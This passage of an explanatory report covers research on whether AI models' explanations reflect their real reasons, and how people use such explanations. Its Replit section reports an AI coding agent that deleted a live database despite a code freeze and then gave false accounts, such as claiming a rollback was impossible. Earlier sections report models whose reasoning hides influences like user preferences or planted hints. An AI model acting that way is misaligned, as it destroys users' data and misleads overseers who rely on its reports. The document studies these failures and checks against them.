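If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning discloses this in 40% of them, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) contain undisclosed tailoring. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between the two sources by at most 7 points. The exact rates depend on which AI model judged the reasoning. A second judge found more disclosure in every model, but the main pattern held.

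An agent might choose an expensive camera because the user's emails suggest a high income, but mention only picture quality in its explanation. The user could find out from a log that the agent had read the emails, but not whether they affected its choice.

#### Steps that may not matter

Reasoning can also contain steps that the answer doesn't depend on. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models on film-review and school-maths tasks. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary for the answer. Answers depended much more on the steps in OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used trial and error to train them to reason.

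Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, 2026) tested whether the reasoning steps written by a small model, Qwen3-4B, affect its answer. Where the model had written an intermediate result, they swapped in activations from a run with a different result, instead of editing the text, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. It did for 76.9% of the steps, compared with 11.3% when they made the swap at random positions. They also found that the usual text-editing tests tend to overstate how much the reasoning matters.

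These two results are compatible because the models, tasks and tests differed. An answer can also stay the same after a sentence that contributed to it is deleted, if the remaining text contains the same information. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls faithfulness "an open validation problem" because conclusions vary with the test, the task and the model.

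### Does the explanation help predict the next decision?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that planted hints are becoming less useful as a test because they influence newer models less often, although the preferences in the study by Gema and colleagues still swayed many recent models. The paper's own test assumes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

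1. A model receives a case, such as a patient's details, answers a yes-or-no question about it and explains the answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case, which in most of the datasets differs in no more than two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first answer, and predicts how the first model will answer the similar case.
4. The predictor makes another prediction with the explanation in view.
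5. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about driverless cars. Five models, some of them among the 18, served as predictors.

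The measure, called normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 75% of the time without explanations and 82% with them, the gain is

(0.82 − 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 0.28

so the explanations removed 28% of the errors. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction, 0 no help, and a negative value that the explanations made predictions worse.

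Explanations helped on average for all 18 models, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. Accuracy itself rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average gain was 42.8% on the diabetes data but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations gave no clear benefit or did harm.

#### Explanations from another model

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help a predictor, regardless of which model wrote it. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

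| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

A model's own explanations were more predictive than another model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. But the advantage is small, since explanations from a model with no access to the one it was explaining gave 88% to 95% of the same gain. Most of the predictive value therefore seems to come from guessing well why a model would give that answer.

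#### Explanations that mislead

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate of such explanations was about 15% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and between 5% and 9% for the leading models, including 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men, although its stated principle again required the car to continue. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Each model answered each case only once, so chance may have affected the results, but the first explanation gave readers no reason to think that the victims'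 sex mattered.

In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but no more common than usual when race, sex or age did. The models apparently had trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task, and hidden bias wasn't the usual cause of the misleading explanations.

Some errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers ran two of the models repeatedly to estimate the highest gain any explanation could achieve. The estimated maximum was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose actual gain was 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, whose actual gain was 34.9%. Inconsistent answers therefore account for less than half of each model's shortfall from 100%.

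### Checking explanations against the model's activations

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for influences that its text omits. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts something about the model's behaviour.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) built probes to detect when a hint had changed a model's answer. They used three small open-weight models and included only cases where the reasoning never mentioned the hint. A probe run before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading all the reasoning, and a probe run after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

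*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applies the idea to a model that forecasts events. In 107 cases, removing a news article changed the forecast but left the written reasoning much the same. The probe's output moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of these cases. That is much better than chance, but the probe would still mislead an investigator in about one case in five.

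A probe's result is also hard to interpret if the probe runs after the model has written its reason. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that activations at the end of a model's reasoning matched its stated reason more closely than the correct one. The model had already written that reason by then, so the probe may have only picked up the text. The study suggests that the model constructed its reason while writing rather than reading it from an earlier internal state.

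#### Do the decision and the report share a cause?

Atkinson and colleagues tested this by giving a model preferences that were impossible to guess. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 characters, for example to pick a washing machine for Kafka's character Gregor Samsa. Each character had secret weights for five attributes, such as noise and price. The training data showed the correct choices but not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute.

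| Stage of training | Correlation between choices and secret weights | Correlation between choices and self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| After 3,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could report how it chose, which it learned without being trained to. The researchers then built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately how it chose. In each model, they measured the similarity between the parts used for choosing and the parts used for reporting. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others.

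This is good evidence that a self-report can come from the same source as the decision. But the two groups overlapped, so the method can't reliably sort individual models, let alone individual explanations. The preferences were also simple weighted sums, unlike most real moderation decisions.

#### The sceptical reading

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that most tests of introspection don't show that models can introspect. In some of these tests, a model predicts labels that researchers have derived from its own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict the labels just as well from the input alone, so the models may not have used any knowledge of their own activations.

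Singh and colleagues also re-examined a method from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports that Claude models could sometimes detect when researchers had inserted a concept into their activations. They added cases where only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often misidentified these cases as direct interference, which suggests that they had detected something unusual without identifying its source. Singh and colleagues did not have access to the original Claude models.

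*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is more favourable, concluding from its own benchmark that leading models do have privileged access to how they will behave, though the ability doesn't carry over easily between tasks. This doesn't settle the seller's case, because even a model with some capacity for introspection may not have used it when it explained the camera's removal.

### The dispute over faithfulness tests

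In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues doubt both the explanations and the tests of them. They argue that a model explains its answer by the same process that produced it, with no separate information about how that process went. They also argue that asking for an explanation can change the decision. If the marketplace reran the camera case and asked for reasons this time, the model might write "keep".

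Their case against the tests starts with the erratic behavior of language models. The same prompt can produce different answers, and removing a comma can change the answer. Models may also answer from general knowledge after researchers remove the relevant words from the input. If an auditor deletes "new account" from the camera's data and the decision changes, the cause may be the deleted fact or only the altered wording.

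The study by Mayne and colleagues avoids some of these problems. It takes most of its similar cases from real data instead of deleting words, and its results held when the researchers varied the prompts. It also estimates how much of the error comes from inconsistent answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues exclude tests of prediction from their discussion in a footnote, so they don't address the study's central measure. Their claim that models have no access to the process behind their answers looks too strong, given the results of Atkinson and colleagues.

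An explanation can help people predict a language model's decisions without giving their cause. Suppose a model removes listings with "quick sale" in the title, and most of those listings are also cheap. An explanation that cites the low price would help an observer predict most removals. That might satisfy a regulator who wanted to know which listings were at risk, but a seller who raised the price and kept the title would have the listing removed again.

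Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer to judge self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. They suggest treating these explanations as arguments for a person to weigh. For example, a medical model could set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. But they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal doesn't remove the need for better tests of faithfulness.

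#### What an average gain means for one seller

Suppose predictors judge 100 similar cases, and explanations raise the number of correct predictions from 75 to 82. The explanations may have corrected seven errors and caused none, or corrected 15 and caused eight. The gain is 0.28 either way (a net seven of the original 25 errors), and a seller with one explanation can't tell whether it helps or misleads.

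In the study, 7% of explanations from typical leading models were highly misleading. At that rate, about 70 of the marketplace's 1,000 removals a day would come with a highly misleading explanation. The real figure could be higher or lower, because none of the seven datasets involved moderation. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. In early experiments, they found that explanations tended to be more helpful when the model stated higher confidence, but high stated confidence doesn't guarantee that the explanation in a particular notice is reliable.

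To test a model's explanation of one removal, someone has to change the detail the model gave as its reason and rerun the case. The model's answers vary, so this has to be done several times.

### What the Replit agent wrote and what had happened

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which was supposed to prevent any changes. Much of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's own screenshots and posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion.

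| What the agent wrote | What other evidence showed |
|---|---|
| The database "appears empty", so something must have cleared it | The agent had deleted the data |
| A rollback to an earlier version was impossible | Lemkin tried the rollback and recovered the data |
| It had panicked when its queries came back empty | Nothing made public could confirm or refute this |

The first statement comes from PC Gamer, which also reports that the agent acknowledged the deletion when Lemkin asked directly. A user who hadn't asked might have blamed a technical fault. A log of database commands would have shown the deletion without anyone having to ask the agent.

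The second statement could have done the most damage, because a user who believed it might have given up on recovering the data. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent had also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack points out that, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback covered database changes. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or didn't know about the recovery options.

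The claim about panic is different because no log of commands could test it. A frightened junior engineer might well give panic as a reason, and such accounts are common in the text that models learn from. Testing the claim would require evidence from the model's activations, and researchers would first have to agree on what panic in a language model would look like.

Masad announced separate test and live databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. These measures work whether or not the agent's explanation of its actions was true.

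### Tying each stated reason to a logged fact

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend a restrictive prompt, a fixed output format and a verification step as safeguards for language models that put technical explanations into words. A marketplace could apply all three to its moderation model.

1. Before the decision, ordinary software writes numbered facts to the decision log, such as the account's age, the price and the market price.
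2. The model returns its decision with reasons from a fixed list, and cites the number of a logged fact for each.
3. Software checks that the fact exists and supports the reason. "New account", for instance, requires an age of less than 30 days.
4. Software changes the cited fact and reruns the decision 20 times.
5. The notice contains only the reasons that pass, in prepared sentences with values copied from the log.

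Suppose the model removes the camera in 19 of 20 runs with the original facts. The checks on its reasons might then give these results:

| Stated reason | Logged fact | Removals in 20 runs after changing the fact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New account | 4 days old | 5 | Goes in the notice |
| Low price | €150, against a market price of €600 | 3 | Goes in the notice |
| Short description | 12 words | 19 | Software drops it, because it made no difference |
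| Stolen photographs | None | Not tested | Software drops it, because no fact supports it |

Step 3 checks for invented facts, and step 4 checks for true facts that didn't affect the decision. Without step 4, the notice could have wrongly cited the short description, an accurate detail, as a reason.

The checks cover only the reasons the model gives. If the words "quick sale" also contributed to the removal and the model didn't mention them, the software would never test them. To look for such omissions, the marketplace would have to vary other parts of the listing as well, as feature attribution methods do. Step 4 can also reject a real cause. If a new account and a low price were each enough for removal, changing either one alone would make no difference, and the software would drop both. It should therefore also test reasons in combination.

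Suppose a shopping agent writes that it chose a shop because it had the lowest price for a camera. Software can check this against the prices in the log of pages the agent opened, and reject the reason if another shop offered the same camera for €10 less. Even if the shop was the cheapest, the agent may have chosen it for another reason, such as an advert on the page. In the Replit case, the agent stated that a rollback was impossible. A rule requiring every claim about recovery to cite a response from the recovery tool would have blocked that statement unless the agent had tried a rollback.

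In a stricter design, a written rule determines whether a listing is removed, and the language model only reads the listing and fills in fields, such as whether the description asks buyers to pay outside the marketplace. As with Rudin's readable models, the notice can then state the rule itself, but the marketplace may catch fewer frauds. The model's reading of the description remains unexplained, and a seller who disputes it needs a person to read the description.

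## What users understand and do after reading an explanation

Even if the marketplace's notice truthfully gives the new account and the low price as the reasons for the removal, the seller may skim it, misread it, or accept it without noticing that the €600 market price is for a newer camera. Many experiments have tested what people do with explanations, but they measure different outcomes that are easy to confuse.

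| Outcome | How researchers can measure it | The camera's seller |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ask people whether they like or trust the system | Finds the notice helpful |
| Understanding | Ask people to predict the system's output, or to solve new cases alone | Can tell whether a price of €300 would have kept the camera on sale |
| Correct reliance | Count how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice | Believes the notice only if the removal was right |
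| Successful challenge | Count how many wrong decisions people get reversed | Disputes the €600 figure and gets the camera back on sale |

The seller needs the last of these, and a notice can achieve any of the others without it.

### Explanations with no content

In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let the researcher go first. For a small request, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. The empty reason "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well, at 93%.

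*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tried the same idea on a nutrition app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used the app to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad, and it recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw explanations with some real content, and the third saw empty ones, such as that the app needed personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

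| Explanation | Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Empty | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups were so small that chance alone would produce a gap as large as 0 to 4 about 9% of the time. The study measured trust and willingness to follow advice, but it couldn't measure correct reliance because salad was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong for the mother.

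*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) also tested understanding, in a larger experiment with 189 people. Participants chose the best age for imaginary Americans to start drawing Social Security, the US public pension. They practised on ten cases, with or without explanations, and then did ten more without help. An empty explanation, for example, only repeated that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits, while a useful one added that the person had a long lifespan, so it was worth waiting for a higher monthly payment.

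In the test, people given useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those given empty explanations and 2.87 for those given none. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant, although useful explanations also led to higher bonus payments than empty ones or none. People were about equally satisfied with the AI agent whether their explanations were useful or empty, but those given empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than those given none.

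An explanation can even make people less likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's guesses about which Eurovision songs had won. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. Most participants favoured their own intuition, which may be stronger for pop songs than for calorie counts.

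*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. That correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20²). The analysis can't show whether the systems deserved the trust. A marketplace that surveyed its sellers might get good trust scores for a notice that mentions only "signs of fraud".

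### Understanding a model and still accepting its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but the model used either two or eight features, and its formula was either visible or hidden.

People who saw the two-feature formula of a model that priced apartments were the best at predicting its output, so they understood it better. Yet they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a hidden eight-feature model, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people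 who couldn't.

The likely reason was information overload. In the last experiment, the researchers showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual layout, and the difference essentially disappeared.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested reliance directly. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so participants could improve just by agreeing with it. Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as people, with about 100 participants in each condition. In one task, participants classified beer reviews as positive or negative. People scored 82% alone, and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted scored 88%, which wasn't a significant difference.

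This flat average hid two opposing effects. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Even an improved average can hide an increase in over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice. Suppose an AI answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and explanations raise acceptance of its right answers from 90% to 95% and of its wrong answers from 40% to 60%. Overall accuracy rises from 85.2% to 86.2%, but people accept 50% more wrong answers.

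### When checking is cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little reason to check it.

In five studies, 731 people had to find the right exit from a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path in its explanation crossed a wall. In small and medium mazes, highlighting this path didn't reduce over-reliance on the AI. In large mazes it did, because following a highlighted line was much easier than solving the maze. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation.

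Another 15 people saw the AI's path turn blue wherever it went through a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. Raising the reward for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

These explanations always exposed the AI's mistakes, and the maze on the screen contained everything needed to check them. Some parts of the camera's notice are also easy to check. The seller can look up the camera's price in a minute and has a good reason to do so, but can't check whether a four-day-old account makes fraud more likely. An explanation can also be easy to check and still unfaithful, like the false claim about stolen photographs.

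### Experiments with language models

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from an invented language model called Theta. Some answers were wrong, and each came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The explanations gave reasons to think the answer was correct but didn't describe how the model had reached it.

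Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues had found with an earlier kind of AI. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so.

Explanations and sources also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. If notices have the same effect, a fluent explanation could discourage the seller from asking where the €600 came from.

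In most other recent experiments, explanations also raised confidence more reliably than they improved decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 49.8% of questions correctly after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. They would have done better to follow the AI, which was about 76% accurate. The effect of the explanation didn't depend on whether the AI was right.

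Experience with AI may affect how often people follow its wrong suggestions. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people given text explanations dropped their own choice for a wrong AI suggestion in 73.3% of cases if they had no experience with AI, and in 36.9% if they did. With bar charts, the experienced group did so in 59.0% of cases. The paper reports no statistical test of these differences.

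The argument that explanations help when they make answers easy to check has also held up fairly well. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found in a tutoring experiment that written reasoning increased over-reliance but highlights in the text didn't. Kim and colleagues' results for sources also fit the argument, since a link gives people a way to check an answer.

### Removal notices on Reddit

Most field evidence on moderation notices comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators run the communities. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after a moderator or bot had removed one of their posts. Of these users, 37% didn't understand why the post was removed, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to be willing to post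 again.

In another 2019 study, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert examined behaviour in a sample of 32 million posts. According to the abstract, as reproduced in the forum thread *Transparency in moderation really matters*, users who received explanations had lower odds of later removals. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, reports similar results from a study of about 10,000 Reddit users by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and received more upvotes, and both effects were stronger if they had received a reason.

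None of these studies assigned explanations at random. Moderators may explain more often to users who seem willing to learn, and those users might have improved anyway. In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) addressed a similar problem with removals by separating the effect of having a comment removed from the effect of having written a bad one. Removal reduced rule-breaking straight afterwards, but they found no evidence that it improved behaviour in other ways.

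*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, covers 11.8 million removal notices from 2021 to 2025. Users complied more after notices from bots than from moderators' personal or shared accounts, but this may be only because bots handle easier cases, such as badly formatted titles. Elaborate explanations were associated with less resistance in routine cases but could backfire for serious violations. In the analysis of wording, only 33 of the 480 combinations tested remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

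Zhou and colleagues count users as compliant if they keep posting and avoid further removals. By that measure, a user who stops writing about a subject after a mistaken removal counts as a success. If the camera's seller stopped selling cheap electronics, the marketplace would also record fewer violations, even though its original decision was wrong.

### What the seller needs from a notice

None of these studies measured how many people got a wrong decision reversed. Overturn rates like those of Appeals Centre Europe cover only people who had already decided to appeal. Several things have to happen before that. Suppose the marketplace wrongly removes 100 listings because of bad market prices. If 80% of the sellers open the notice, half of those spot the error, 60% of those appeal, and 70% of the appeals succeed, then

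100 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.70 ≈ 17

sellers get their listings back. If the notice leaves out the market price, hardly anyone will spot the error, and a fairer appeals process won't help much. A satisfying notice could even lower the total, because contented sellers have less reason to appeal.

The marketplace could measure this by randomly sending each seller one of two versions of the notice. Staff would recheck every removal in the trial to find the wrong ones, then compare the share of these that sellers in each group got reversed. To detect a rise from 20% to 35% with the usual 95% confidence and 80% power, the marketplace would need about 135 wrongly removed listings per group. If 5% of removals are wrong, staff would have to recheck about 5,400 removals, or less than six days' worth. They should also count appeals from sellers whose listings were real frauds, since a more detailed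 notice may help those sellers too. At the end, staff would restore any wrongly removed listings that were still offline.

#### Short notices, with more on request

The apartment experiments support keeping notices short. In the first two, people who saw the full eight-feature formula were the worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices. The camera notice could open with the three facts the seller can check (an account four days old, a price of €150 and a market price of €600) and put the score, the model version and the counterfactuals behind a link.

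Bansal and colleagues tested an AI that argued for the second most likely answer only when it was unsure of the first. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

When an explanation gives detail only on request, few people may request it. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people rarely clicked on the sources in a language model's answers. Platforms don't appear to publish how many users open panels such as "Why am I seeing this ad?", so outsiders can't tell whether many do.

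The people who most need the detail may be the least likely to look at it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, found that people who trusted the AI more used its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence less (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A seller who trusts the marketplace might read "market price €600" and never open the link that shows which camera the price is for. The marketplace should therefore put the camera's model name next to the price in the notice itself.
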